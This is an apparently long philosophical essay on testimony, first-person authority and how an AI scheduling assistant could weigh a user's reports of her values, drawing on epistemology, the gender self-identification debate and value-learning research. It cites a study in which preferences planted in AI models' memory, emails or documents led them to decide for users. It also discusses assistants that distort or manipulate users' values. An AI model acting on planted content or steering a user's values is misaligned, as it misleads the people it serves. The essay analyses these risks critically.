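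The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one argument that assurance differs from evidence. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that you were there, whether or not you meant to leave it, while an assurance supports a claim only because the speaker meant it to. This doesn't show that an assurance isn't also evidence. A signature binds the signer only if she meant to sign, and it is still good evidence of what she agreed to.

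Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, works out what telling involves. On his definition, a speaker sincerely tells a hearer something if and only if the hearer recognises that, in asserting it, she intends:

1. that he gain access to a prima facie entitlement to believe it, meaning a right to believe it that other reasons can defeat;
2. that he recognise this first intention;
3. that he gain access to the entitlement as a direct result of recognising it.

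The hearer acquires the entitlement only if he then trusts her.

People sometimes avoid telling others what they think so that they won't have to answer for it. In one of Hinchman's examples, Stephen wants Anna to see that she was cruel to her mother, but knows they will quarrel if he tells her so. So he murmurs, as if to himself, that some of her remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna now has evidence of what he thinks, but she can't demand that he justify it, as she could if he had told her.

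A hearer has obligations too. If you tell a man that it is noon and he doesn't treat your word as any reason to believe it, he slights you. He doesn't slight you if he doubts only your watch, perhaps because he saw you drop it. This distinction is difficult to apply to values. When Mara reports her priorities, her self-knowledge plays roughly the role of the watch, so the assistant can hardly doubt it without doubting her.

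Hinchman thinks trust is unreasonable if the speaker is unreliable on the subject, or if there is good evidence of her unreliability that the hearer ought to have. On some subjects, simply telling someone the answer is evidence of unreliability. For example, a colleague who stops you in the hall and tells you what consciousness is shows that she has no idea how hard the problem is. Mara's quick answer about her priorities might be a milder case. Even if it isn't, the assistant's entitlement to trust her may depend on whether she is a reliable judge of her priorities, and her assurance can't establish that.

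### The eavesdropper

Lackey's best-known objection to the assurance view uses a story about an eavesdropper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and neither of you realises that Evelyn is listening. She knows as much about your friend as you do, is as good at judging what people say, and has no more reason for doubt. Your friend has assured only you, yet it is hard to see why your belief should be better justified than hers.

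Hinchman would answer that Evelyn needs evidence that your friend is trustworthy, while you may trust your friend without it. But if the two of you had to bet on whether the shop was open, you should accept the same odds. If you both walk there and find it shut, though, you can complain that your friend misled you, while Evelyn can blame only herself.

Mara may type "my children matter more to me than promotion" to the assistant, or she may write it in an email to her sister that the assistant later finds in her stored messages. On the assurance view, if she wrote it in the email, she told only her sister. But all else being equal, the assistant should change its estimate of her priorities by the same amount in both cases.

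In practice, other things are rarely equal. Mara may be franker with her sister, or she may be defending herself because her sister thinks she works too much. Hinchman mentions that people sometimes find a remark more convincing when they overhear it than when someone says it to them. The assistant should consider why Mara wrote each sentence when deciding how much weight to give it.

But whom she addressed does affect who is responsible for what happens next. Suppose the assistant turns down a Saturday meeting because she said her children come first, and she loses a client. If she told the assistant this so that it would plan around them, she shares the responsibility. If it found the statement in a private email, she could fairly ask why it acted on something she never told it. An assurance therefore seems to matter more for what the assistant may do with a report than for how likely the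 report is to be true.

### Can a machine receive an assurance?

If a machine cannot be told anything in Hinchman's sense, then Mara can only ever give her assistant evidence.

There is a good case that a language model can be told things. Hinchman's definition requires the hearer to recognise what the speaker intends, and a language model can often work out whether a remark is a joke, an order or something its user wants it to rely on. Critics of the assurance view already complain that the definition demands too much of human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most children cannot recognise thoughts about other people's thoughts until they are about five or six, and autistic people may be able to do so only much later, if at all. Yet they learn from what their parents tell them. Relaxing the definition to include young children would make it harder to exclude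 language models on the ground that they lack real understanding.

Hinchman's account of trust could also apply, in part, to machines. He describes trust as a willed dependence that would end if the hearer had evidence that the speaker was untrustworthy. Such trust requires much the same alertness to defeaters that Goldberg and Henderson require of hearers, and an assistant can be alert in this way.

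Hinchman thinks trust is more than a disposition to believe. A person who trusts a speaker takes responsibility for doing so, can be asked whether it was reasonable, and can complain if the speaker misleads him. If Mara lies to her scheduling app, it is hard to see what complaint the app could have, since she is the one who ends up with a bad calendar. Her children might complain, because their weekends depend on the calendar, but she wasn't talking to them.

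Mara may not be offering an assurance either. Someone who ticks a box on a form gives information without inviting anyone's trust. But typing full sentences to an assistant that replies is more like talking to someone, and a user may well feel ignored if the assistant disregards what she said.

Mara can probably address a machine in a limited sense, because she can intend it to rely on her word and it can respond to that intention. Whether she can owe it the truth depends on whether a machine can be wronged, which a theory of testimony can't settle. The assistant can estimate her priorities without knowing the answer, since Evelyn's case suggests that an assurance doesn't make a statement more likely to be true.

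### When disbelief is unjust

A hearer can wrong a speaker as well as slight her. Miranda Fricker (not the Fricker of *Against Gullibility*) uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice against a social group she belongs to. *You Think You Know Someone* (Henckel, 2025) recounts her example from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Tom Ripley has murdered Dickie Greenleaf, and Dickie's fiancée, Marge, has good reason to suspect him. Dickie's father dismisses her with "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." In Miranda Fricker's view, he wrongs Marge specifically as someone who knows things.

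People who are repeatedly disbelieved may also lose confidence in their own judgement. Henckel thinks this is especially damaging when they are talking about themselves, because they may give up a true belief about who they are. An assistant that kept questioning Mara's priorities could harm her in this way even if it never told her she was wrong.

Checking what people say is not necessarily unjust. In *Comments on Miranda Fricker's Epistemic Injustice*, Goldberg (2010) explains that Fricker wants hearers to stay critically alert and objects to theories that leave their critical faculties in "snooze mode". Goldberg replies that this objection works only against the most permissive kind of default trust, not against versions that include a monitoring condition.

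An assistant that checks everyone by the same rule doesn't give anyone less credibility out of prejudice, but the rule may still burden some people more than others. Suppose the assistant questions every user who says that family comes first but works most weekends. Nurses whose employers set their shifts will have to explain themselves far more often than office workers, even if both groups know their priorities equally well. Even if the designers had no prejudice against nurses, nurses can fairly complain if the designers learn of the problem and do nothing.

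Checking some groups more closely needs a better justification. Miranda Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice doesn't cover a hearer who gives people less credibility because the evidence supports it. But there is little such evidence about people's reports of their values. Morris and colleagues found no personal characteristic that reliably predicted how well people knew the weights behind their choices.

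Suppose Mara had said that promotion came first. An assistant that had absorbed common ideas about mothers might ask whether she was sure, but accept the same statement from her husband. Doubting only her would be testimonial injustice and also bad reasoning. People expect mothers to say that their children come first, so a mother who says the opposite is less likely to be trying to make a good impression.

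People can also be disbelieved because of prejudice about the topic they raise. Henckel describes a case, devised by the philosopher Davis, in which a respected male doctor brings up fibromyalgia at a conference. His colleagues dismiss him because they associate the condition with women they regard as attention-seekers. The assistant could similarly disbelieve a father who says he wants to be home for bath time.

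### Authority over one's own gender

Philosophers have discussed in detail what people owe to one another's statements about themselves in the debate over gender self-identification. Many of them start from the view that others should normally accept what trans people say about their gender. Someone who thinks that biology settles whether a person is a man or a woman will reject this starting point, and will say that a sincere statement shows only how the speaker sees herself. The debate is useful here because it separates three kinds of first-person authority:

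- *Epistemic* authority means that others should believe the speaker because she is in the best position to know.
- *Ethical* authority means that others owe it to her, as someone entitled to run her own life, to treat her word as decisive.
- *Metaphysical* authority means that her sincere statement makes itself true.

In *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority*, Bettcher (2009) argues that trans people have first-person authority over their own gender. Turyn explains in *Gender and First-Person Authority* that Bettcher means ethical authority. Bettcher thinks self-deception and wishful thinking are too common for people to count as experts on their own attitudes. If authority depended on how well people know themselves, someone else might turn out to know better. She instead bases it on autonomy, which includes keeping one's attitudes private and taking responsibility for them.

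Turyn illustrates her view with a couple, Aaron and Ben, on a date. Ben is tapping his foot, and Aaron may ask whether he wants to go home. If Ben says no, Aaron would wrong him by replying that he does. Even if Aaron had read the foot-tapping correctly, he would be trying to settle something that is Ben's to settle. Bettcher allows that a therapist or a very close friend may sometimes correct a person about her feelings. But an assistant that told Mara that her calendar proved she cared more about promotion would be behaving like Aaron.

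Turyn thinks ethical authority, as Bettcher understands it, is not enough, because it concerns only how people behave. In one example, Dana meets Chris, who is nonbinary, in a bar. Dana believes Chris is really a man, but she uses "they" all evening to avoid giving offence. In another, Evan accepts what other people say about their gender as decisive but treats a trans woman's word as weak evidence, though he is always polite to her. Neither Dana nor Evan behaves badly, yet Chris and the trans woman could reasonably feel hurt if they found out what Dana and Evan believed. Turyn calls this the playing along problem, and argues that we ought to believe what people say about their gender, not just act as if we did.

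Turyn gives several reasons. People's private beliefs tend to affect what they do, especially when they think nobody will notice. Evan's double standard is a testimonial injustice. And some philosophers, including Rima Basu, think a belief can wrong the person it is about even if the believer never acts on it.

Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, points out that these are moral reasons for believing someone and don't make what the person says more likely to be true. She also discusses an objection that Graham Bex-Priestley has heard from activists, who resent moral pressure to say things they think are false and would presumably resent a moral demand to believe them even more. Woollard concludes that a duty to believe what people say about their gender needs further support, namely that they are in a good position to know.

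Henckel argues that hearers should defer by default to a trans person about her gender, although she can be wrong. A trans person has generally thought about her gender for longer than anyone who might correct her, has far more evidence about herself, and often reached her conclusion against strong social pressure. Bettcher disagrees in a 2025 book that Woollard discusses. She observes that many trans people are mistaken about their gender for part of their lives, and that other trans people are often good at recognising this. She adds that knowing more about yourself because you are always present is not the special authority that philosophers had in mind. But a hearer who only wants to know what to believe doesn't need the speaker to have special authority, because the speaker's greater knowledge of herself is a good reason to believe her until someone else has better evidence.

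Others think ethical authority places too heavy a duty on hearers. *Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* objects that ethical authority implies an unqualified duty never to reject what people say about their gender. The paper proposes a "weak" authority without this duty, under which a person gains a right to recognition when she can satisfactorily defend her self-identification against attempts to defeat it.

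This is more modest, but it may require people to defend very personal claims to anyone who challenges them. Woollard thinks that demanding this usually invades a person's privacy, and that a poor answer proves little. If a hostile questioner asked her why she loved her partner, she might say that he does the dishes every night. The questioner might conclude that she valued him as household help, and miss that doing them expresses his commitment to an equal partnership. Mara might answer no better if the assistant asked her to prove that her children came first.

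Woollard defends a combination of all three kinds of authority, none of them absolute. She builds on Bettcher's idea that, in some trans communities, people who state their gender are taking on a category rather than reporting a fact. A successful claim makes the speaker that gender, but a claim can fail if it doesn't fit the rest of the speaker's life and actions. Outsiders rarely know enough to tell, and it is usually intrusive to seek that information and arrogant to assume they know better. Woollard allows exceptions. For example, Sam, who says she is a man, confides in her friend Anna, a trans woman. Anna recognises her own earlier experiences in what Sam tells her and may tentatively suspect that Sam's claim has failed. She hasn't pried, but she should still leave it to Sam to decide.

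Woollard's three kinds of authority apply to value reports to different degrees. Mara can settle what she endorses by making up her mind, but she can't make her children her priority just by saying so. Her epistemic authority is less secure than with most listeners, because an assistant that has read her messages for years knows far more about her than an acquaintance does. Her ethical authority applies most fully, because she gave the assistant access to her messages to organise her week, not to judge whether she was honest about her children.

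### Believing, contradicting and acting

Aaron can suspect that Ben wants to leave and still stay out with him without arguing. Similarly, if Mara asks the assistant to keep her Saturdays free for her children, it can do so without telling her that she is fooling herself, even if it continues to think there is a 0.6 probability that they come first for her.

| Response to Mara's report | Main reason for it | When the assistant should hold back |
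|---|---|---|
| Believing it | Evidence that she is sincere and knows her priorities | The evidence points the other way |
| Not contradicting it | She is entitled to speak for herself | She asks what the assistant thinks |
| Acting on it | She is entitled to decide how to spend her time | The action would seriously harm someone or be hard to undo |

Respect can justify the second and third responses without making Mara's report more likely to be true. If respect alone could raise the assistant's estimate to 0.9, the assistant could learn more about Mara just by deciding to be more respectful, which it can't. McGeer argues that we owe people deference as responsible agents. This supports letting Mara correct her own mistakes, but it isn't evidence that she hasn't made any.

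Turyn's cases show how this separation can go wrong. Hugh thinks his friend Ignacio, who has come out as a trans man, is deluded. He treats Ignacio like any other man, but only because he believes, after watching a video, that this will make Ignacio see his mistake. The assistant would manipulate Mara in the same way if it cleared her Saturdays to show her how much she missed work. It would deceive her if she asked for its opinion and it pretended to have no doubts.

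The assistant can act on Mara's word without holding her to everything she has said. If she asks it to book a meeting on a Saturday she had set aside for her children, it can remind her of the plan and ask whether she wants to make an exception. If she says yes, it should book the meeting, even if it now believes more firmly than she does that her children come first.

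## How a value learner could trust by default

Mara can correct the assistant whenever it asks her, but people install scheduling apps to avoid handling every invitation themselves. So the assistant needs a standing rule for how far to rely on what she has told it. It could accept every value report, accept each one unless a defeater appears, or accept a report only after checking it.

Suppose that on Monday Mara types her sentence about her children and promotion, and on Wednesday a client proposes a Saturday meeting. The assistant knows that she works most weekends.

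| | Accept every report | Accept unless a defeater appears | Accept only after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it believes on Monday | Her children come first | Her children probably come first | Nothing yet about her priorities |
| What it asks her | Nothing | Nothing, unless something counts against the report | What she has given up for her children before, and when |
| What it does on Wednesday | Declines the meeting | Declines the meeting and tells her, so that she can change it | Leaves the invitation for her, or treats it as it did before she spoke |

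If the assistant accepts everything, anyone who can put words in front of it can decide what it believes Mara values. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), researchers asked several AI models twenty questions whose right answer depends on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With only neutral material in memory, the models almost never decided for the user. After the researchers planted a preference there, DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM named one option without explaining the trade-off in 95, 80 and 38 per cent of their answers, respectively. Planting it in an email, a search result or a document had the same effect. Haiku ignored the planted preference, so an assistant doesn't have to be this credulous.

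Even harmless stored preferences caused problems. A preference for short answers led Gemini to decide for the user in 38 per cent of its answers and DeepSeek in 33 per cent, although a user can want a short answer about insurance without revealing how much risk they can accept. An assistant could make the same mistake with Mara's sentence by applying it to school fees or a pay cut when she was thinking only about Saturdays.

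Checking first avoids these mistakes, but the result depends on what the assistant checks against. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. People who gave a quality priority tended to favour answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on the researchers' text measures of it. Someone with only those measures would have concluded that these people didn't know what they wanted. Concrete requests were easier to confirm: people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings. An assistant that insists on checking might therefore soon accept "no calls after five" but never accept anything Mara says about her priorities.

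The app still has to produce a calendar while it checks Mara's report. If it carries on as before until it has finished checking, it will book her Saturdays for work, acting on her past behaviour without having checked that either. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behavioural signals may reflect immediate satisfaction and diverge from a user's long-term values. The app could avoid this by leaving every invitation to Mara, but then she would have no use for it.

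The middle policy helps only if its defeaters are more common among false reports than true ones. Suppose 100 users say that their children come first, and 80 of them are right. If defeaters turn up for 12 of the 20 who are wrong and 8 of the 80 who are right, the assistant questions 20 people and accepts 80 reports, of which 8 are false. Its error rate is 10 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if it accepted every report. Now suppose it treats weekend work as a defeater, but employers set the shifts and a fifth of each group works weekends. It still questions 20 people, and 16 of the 80 reports it accepts are false, so it has annoyed those 20 people without lowering its error rate.

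An assistant would end up checking everyone if its list of defeaters were too long, and would accept every report if it never noticed any. Mara's designers need defeaters that distinguish bad value reports from good ones.

### What can count against a value report

Some defeaters show that a report is false, while others only remove the reason for believing it. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.50 that Mara puts her children first, and her report raises this to 0.90. If the assistant then learns that she would have said the same thing whatever her priorities were, the probability should return to 0.50, not drop to 0.10, because the assistant has learned nothing about her priorities. A private note ranking promotion first could lower the probability below 0.50, because she is more likely to write such a note if she does put promotion first.

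Most of the defeaters special to values are of the kind that removes support.

| Defeater | Example | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty isn't expected | In a custody dispute, Mara tells the court that her children come first | Removes its support |
| Pressure | With her manager copied in, she writes that promotion matters most | Removes its support |
| Self-deception | She describes every Saturday at the office as something she does for the children | Removes its support, and occasionally helps to show that it is false |
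| Preferences adapted to deprivation | After ten years of being passed over, she says that she doesn't care about promotion | Often leaves it true, but weakens the case for acting on it |
| Influence by the assistant | The app suggests "family first" as her priority and she accepts | Removes its support as independent evidence, though it may have become true |

Armstrong gives political debates and courtrooms as examples of settings where nobody expects an honest account of someone's values. He thinks people largely agree about such cases, and know that others speak more honestly in relaxed private settings than in stressful public ones. But they know this by intuition, which a designer would have to turn into rules. A rule that discounted everything said in court would discount Mara even if she admitted to the judge that work had usually come first, an admission that would be rather convincing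 because it would damage her case in a custody dispute.

Pressure works the same way, because it usually pushes in one direction. If Mara tells her manager that her children come first, she is saying what he doesn't want to hear, so the assistant has more reason to believe her than if she had typed it into the app. The assistant therefore has to consider what the listener wanted as well as whether she was under pressure. *AutoToM* (2025), a system for inferring what people think, takes a step toward this. When it estimates how likely a remark is, it assumes that someone who wants to help others will say what she believes, and that someone who wants to hinder them will say something else. But when Mara is under pressure, she is talking to somebody else, so she is neither helping nor hindering the app. And if she is deceiving herself, she is saying what she believes, so this method wouldn't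 detect the error.

Self-deception is the easiest defeater to abuse. Whenever Mara's calendar doesn't match what she says she values, the assistant could say that she is fooling herself, and she could hardly prove otherwise. The assistant should need some evidence besides the mismatch, for instance that she opens every message about weekend bonuses but leaves unread the ones from school about matches she has missed. Even this is ambiguous, because a mother who cares a great deal may avoid such messages out of guilt. Such evidence should therefore usually make the assistant less sure of her report, but seldom convince it that the opposite is true.

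People whose circumstances deny them something often stop wanting it, like Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. When Mara, who has been denied promotion, says that she no longer cares about it, she may be sincere and right. It would be a mistake for the assistant to become less confident that she means it, and a worse mistake to start applying for posts on her behalf. Her history does weaken the inference from "she doesn't want this" to "she is better off without it". It also makes it less certain that she would endorse her indifference on reflection, since she might change her mind if someone offered her the job. The assistant can mention that a post has opened and let her answer, since some people who give up on promotion have found better things to do.

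### When the assistant has shaped the answer

The last defeater in the table is the only one the assistant causes, and real conversations give some idea of how common it is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to judgements that don't fit her own values, or have her act against those values. In the paper's example, someone who thinks a forest matters talks to an assistant about a building project and, without noticing the pressure, comes to believe that economic needs should take priority over the forest.

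Severe forms of this potential appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They were more common when people talked about relationships or how they live, which is where questions like Mara's come up. The researchers mostly measured potential rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user really values. But they did find people who had sent messages the assistant wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

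Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation, so Mara's satisfaction is not evidence that the assistant has not interfered with her values.

It would help to know what she would have said if the assistant had suggested the opposite. The app's makers could find this out for their users in general by suggesting "family first" to half of them and "career first" to the other half. If 80 per cent accept the suggestion in both groups, acceptance is no evidence of what a user values. But the choice blindness experiments suggest that some users would come to believe the priority they had been shown, which is a serious side effect for a test meant to calibrate a calendar. It would be safer to ask an open question before suggesting anything, and to keep the first answer separate from later ones.

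Influence on a person's values is not always a defeater for her reports of them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against preventing every change in what users want, because people often consent to being changed. It recommends learning their meta-preferences, their preferences about how their own preferences should develop. Mara might want the app to help her care less about work. If it succeeds, her later reports will show its influence but still be good reports of what she then values. However, her consent is also a value report, and the app could have influenced it too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that philosophers are still debating which changes in a person's values are legitimate. A designer can't wait for them to finish, but can at least record what Mara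 said before the app began advising her.

### When a mistake would be costly

Suppose acting on Mara's report does 1 unit of good if the report is true and *L* units of harm if it is false, while doing nothing does neither. If *p* is the probability that the report is true, acting is worthwhile on average when

p > L / (1 + L)

When a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good, *p* has to be above 0.50 to justify acting. If the harm would be nine times as large, *p* has to be above 0.90, and if it would be 99 times as large, above 0.99. An assistant that puts *p* at 0.82 can therefore reasonably block out a Saturday, but it shouldn't turn down the Singapore post.

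Some philosophers think that high stakes can also make the belief itself unjustified. An assistant that reasons with probabilities doesn't need this idea. If the Singapore employer doubled the salary, Mara's report would be no less likely to be true, so the assistant would have no reason to change its estimate of 0.82. The higher salary would change how sure the assistant must be before acting. It would also make searching for defeaters more worthwhile, and what the assistant finds may well change the estimate.

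Irreversible actions need extra care even when little money is at stake. If the assistant wrongly declines a client's meeting and Mara notices that evening, she can restore it, and the assistant learns from the correction. She couldn't undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. She did want a cheap flight, so a stricter standard for believing her would not have helped. The agent needed to show her the itinerary before paying.

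A rule of always waiting before an irreversible action would be too simple, because waiting can also be irreversible. If Mara's daughter has her only recital on Saturday and the assistant spends the week looking for evidence that Mara wants to go, Mara may miss it.

When the stakes are high and there is time to ask, the assistant should ask for a decision rather than better evidence of the person's values. If it asks, "Shall I turn down the Singapore post?", Mara can settle the question by answering, without having to convince the assistant that her children come first. This works only if she is free to answer as she likes, so the assistant should look especially for pressure when the stakes are high. If her manager is on the call when she says yes, the assistant should ask again later.

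### What existing methods take on trust

Designers of real systems rarely discuss testimony, so readers usually have to infer their trust in people from a modelling assumption. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define. Researchers who don't distinguish a taste from a priority are unlikely to ask whether people report one better than the other.

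Armstrong is an exception, since he states his assumptions openly. In an earlier post also called *Normative assumptions*, he suggests assuming that people's expressions of regret carry true information about what they want. If someone receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says he is happy with the sword or unhappy with the phone, this assumption lets us conclude that he values the sword more. We still can't conclude that he is rational, because he might be an anti-rational person who wants the sword, intends to lie about it and bungles the lie.

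No evidence could show that this assumption is wrong. Armstrong says such assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward, and that we can ask only whether the definition seems good. This resembles Davidson's view that an interpreter must presume that a speaker is mostly right, because we could not discover that people are mostly wrong on either view. This trust is odd because what the person says partly determines what counts as being right.

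But Armstrong immediately adds exceptions, such as someone who may hide his disappointment when thanking a beloved but formal relative for a present. To find the exceptions, a learner could ask people whether regret in a given situation is likely to be genuine. *Normative assumptions* generalizes this procedure by collecting many statements about values, along with statements about those statements, and using machine learning to find the pattern. The statements about statements supply defeaters for the others. If enough people say that nobody tells the truth about presents to a grandmother, the learner will discount what grandsons say. This is close to anti-reductionism with a monitoring condition, except that the people who supply the exceptions are trusted without monitoring, which is where Armstrong's regress begins. People will also supply the familiar exceptions, and may miss one imagined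 by a reader of the post on regret, in which a man regrets every choice he makes, so his regret tells us nothing about what he wanted.

### Learning from what people say

Other researchers have built systems that infer a reward from ordinary language. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, consider a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the most expensive. From the choice alone, a system might conclude that she likes expensive flights. But she could have said "the expensive flight", and she named the airline, so the airline probably matters more to her. The system works this out from a model of how speakers choose their words:

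P(words | reward) = α · P_action + (1 − α) · P_reward

P_action is high for words that would get the listener to pick the right flight now, and P_reward is high for words that accurately describe the speaker's preferences. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The system then uses the speaker's words to infer which preferences would have made her likely to say them.

The second term builds in trust by treating speakers' descriptions of their preferences as accurate. In the experiment, speakers could hardly get their preferences wrong, because the researchers told them which ones to communicate, and only the listener had to work them out. Lin and colleagues also tested the system on the 91 highest-scoring games out of 813, in which the two players had understood each other best. Unlike the speakers in the experiment, Mara has not been told what her priorities are, so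 she could get them wrong.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar assumption, but its system also infers how far ahead the speaker is looking. Participants acted as guides who knew what each kind of mushroom was worth and advised tourists on what to pick. They could give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or describe a feature, such as how much spots are worth. Guides mostly gave instructions when a tourist would visit only the patch in view, but preferred descriptions, which remain useful in new places, when the tourist would go on to unknown patches. A listener that inferred how far ahead each guide was looking scored 0.94 on later choices, compared with 0.79 for one that took the words literally.

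Mara's "keep Saturday free" is an instruction, while her sentence about her children is a description meant to hold for years. An assistant that noticed the difference would be less likely to treat the instruction as a rule about her life. Guides also tended to choose true descriptions even when an exaggeration would have led to better picking, which is mild evidence that people are sincere with a system they are trying to teach.

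Sumers and colleagues warn that a listener with the wrong model of a speaker will draw the wrong conclusions. Their system can revise its view of how far ahead the speaker is looking, but not its assumption that she knows what the mushrooms are worth. Burge's hearer also presumes that the source is rational, but gives up that presumption when there are stronger reasons against it. Sumers and colleagues' system can't do this, so it never rejects a report on the grounds that the speaker lacks competence.

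### Newer methods

More recent systems are better at detecting when they have misunderstood someone. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping assistant for someone who first asks for cake ingredients, then wants a vanilla cake for twelve, and then remembers that it must contain no dairy. The assistant keeps several guesses about her goals. A language model compares the guesses in pairs and picks the one that is more likely given the conversation, and the assistant drops those that are rarely chosen.

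The method builds on a mathematical model called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine work towards the person's goals, which by definition only the person observes. The model therefore builds in first-person authority, and it resembles the acquaintance account, on which people are directly aware of their own states. Ma and colleagues relax this assumption by treating preferences as something people construct while they talk. This suits preferences about a cake, and it fits Moran's view that people often settle what they want by considering the question. But if Mara says in October that promotion comes first, the assistant will update its record of her goals, and the method doesn't distinguish a change of mind from the correction of a mistake she made in June.

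*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a person's words with her actions. A driver in a simulator nudges the wheel of a semi-autonomous car near a construction zone and says "Stay far from the cones!" The nudge alone might mean that she wants to change lanes, and the words alone don't specify a distance. A language model estimates which features she is talking about, how much the car should change, and how precisely her words specify the change, which it expresses as a confidence score *m* between 0 and 1. In one suggested formula, the uncertainty attached to her words is proportional to (1 − m) / (ε + m), where ε is a tiny constant, so the uncertainty almost vanishes when *m* is close to 1.

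Mara's priorities can be placed on a scale where positive numbers favour her children and negative ones favour promotion. Suppose her calendar suggests −1, with a variance of 1, and her words suggest +2. Here the formula is taken to give the variance of her words, with a constant of proportionality of 1 and ε = 0.01, and each source is weighted by the inverse of its variance. If her words are vague and *m* is 0.1, the combined estimate is −0.67, which favours promotion. If they are precise and *m* is 0.9, it is +1.70, which favours her children. "My children matter more to me than promotion" is about as precise as such a sentence can be, so it would get a lot of weight. But its precision shows only that the assistant has understood her, and she can be clear even if she is fooling herself.

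This does no harm with cones, because drivers know whether they want to hit them. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, QuickLAP reduced the error in the inferred preferences by more than 70 per cent compared with simpler methods. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) also combines what people say with what they do, and compares the result with methods that use only one. In such systems actions can outweigh words, so evidence limits how much the words are trusted. These systems come closer to giving words some weight from the start, as Graham recommends, than to accepting them outright.

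A learner could go further and adjust its trust to the individual speaker. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) describes an experiment in which builders follow instructions that sometimes leave out the number or colour of the blocks. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, always means what the context suggests. Another, Literal Lisa, means something else in eight of her twelve incomplete instructions. After each attempt the builder learns what the speaker intended, and so has evidence for asking Lisa more questions. A local reductionist would approve of basing trust on the speaker's record, but a value learner gets no such feedback about Mara's priorities.

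### Asking for the story behind the value

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) want a set of values to guide a chatbot used by everyone, not a profile of one person, but their method involves closer questioning than the others. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, and asked what a chatbot should consider when answering a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. A language model then interviewed each participant.

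If someone began with a slogan like "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asked about meaningful choices the person had made and what they had paid attention to in each. It used the answers to write a "values card", which the participant could edit. The researchers argue that only people who have regularly acted on a value know in detail what it is like to choose by it, so slogans and social pressure are less likely to produce a false claim.

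Mara's assistant should ask this question. Fricker would recognise the approach, since the interviewer wants some reason to think this speaker knows what she is talking about. But a strict reductionist would object that the story is more testimony from the same person, and the interviewer never checks whether the choice happened. Klingefjord and colleagues say their method is robust only against well-meaning participants, such as people who have picked up a slogan without thinking much about it.

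Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt that the process had represented them well. People who had started with ideological statements were just as likely as others to say that their values expressed what they cared about. These results are encouraging if the aim is a process that people accept, but they are weaker evidence of accuracy, because people would also be pleased with a card that flattered them.

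Participants also reported a better understanding of what mattered to them, though the interviewer's wording may have influenced them. The risk of influence is clearer in the next stage, which was meant to find out which values people consider wiser. A language model wrote stories about someone moving from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. They could test this by showing half the participants a story in which the person moves the other way. Other people's votes can change how a value ranks, but nothing in the process can show that a participant never held that value.

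### The assistants people use

Companies that make general assistants have to settle these questions for millions of people at once. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company intends Claude to behave, plays a crucial part in training, and takes precedence over the company's other guidance. When a company shapes an assistant this way, it sets much of the assistant's default trust in people like Mara before she types anything, though what she types can still change what the assistant thinks of her. Like Goldberg's children, the assistant depends on others to have judged speakers well.

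AI models from different companies differ in how much weight they give by default to what people say they want. Ellis and Huang had 267 American adults choose between gambles and write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only their earlier choices predicted 74 per cent of their later ones, and an agent given only their instructions predicted 71 per cent. When the choices and instructions pointed to different gambles, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was more likely than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions. Ellis and Huang think this fits known differences in how the companies train their models.

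Users may not be good at choosing which evidence their assistant should follow. When Ellis and Huang offered that choice, people picked the agent that predicted them better no more often than chance. So if two assistants read the same sentence and the same calendar but booked different Saturdays for Mara, she might have no reliable way to tell which had understood her.
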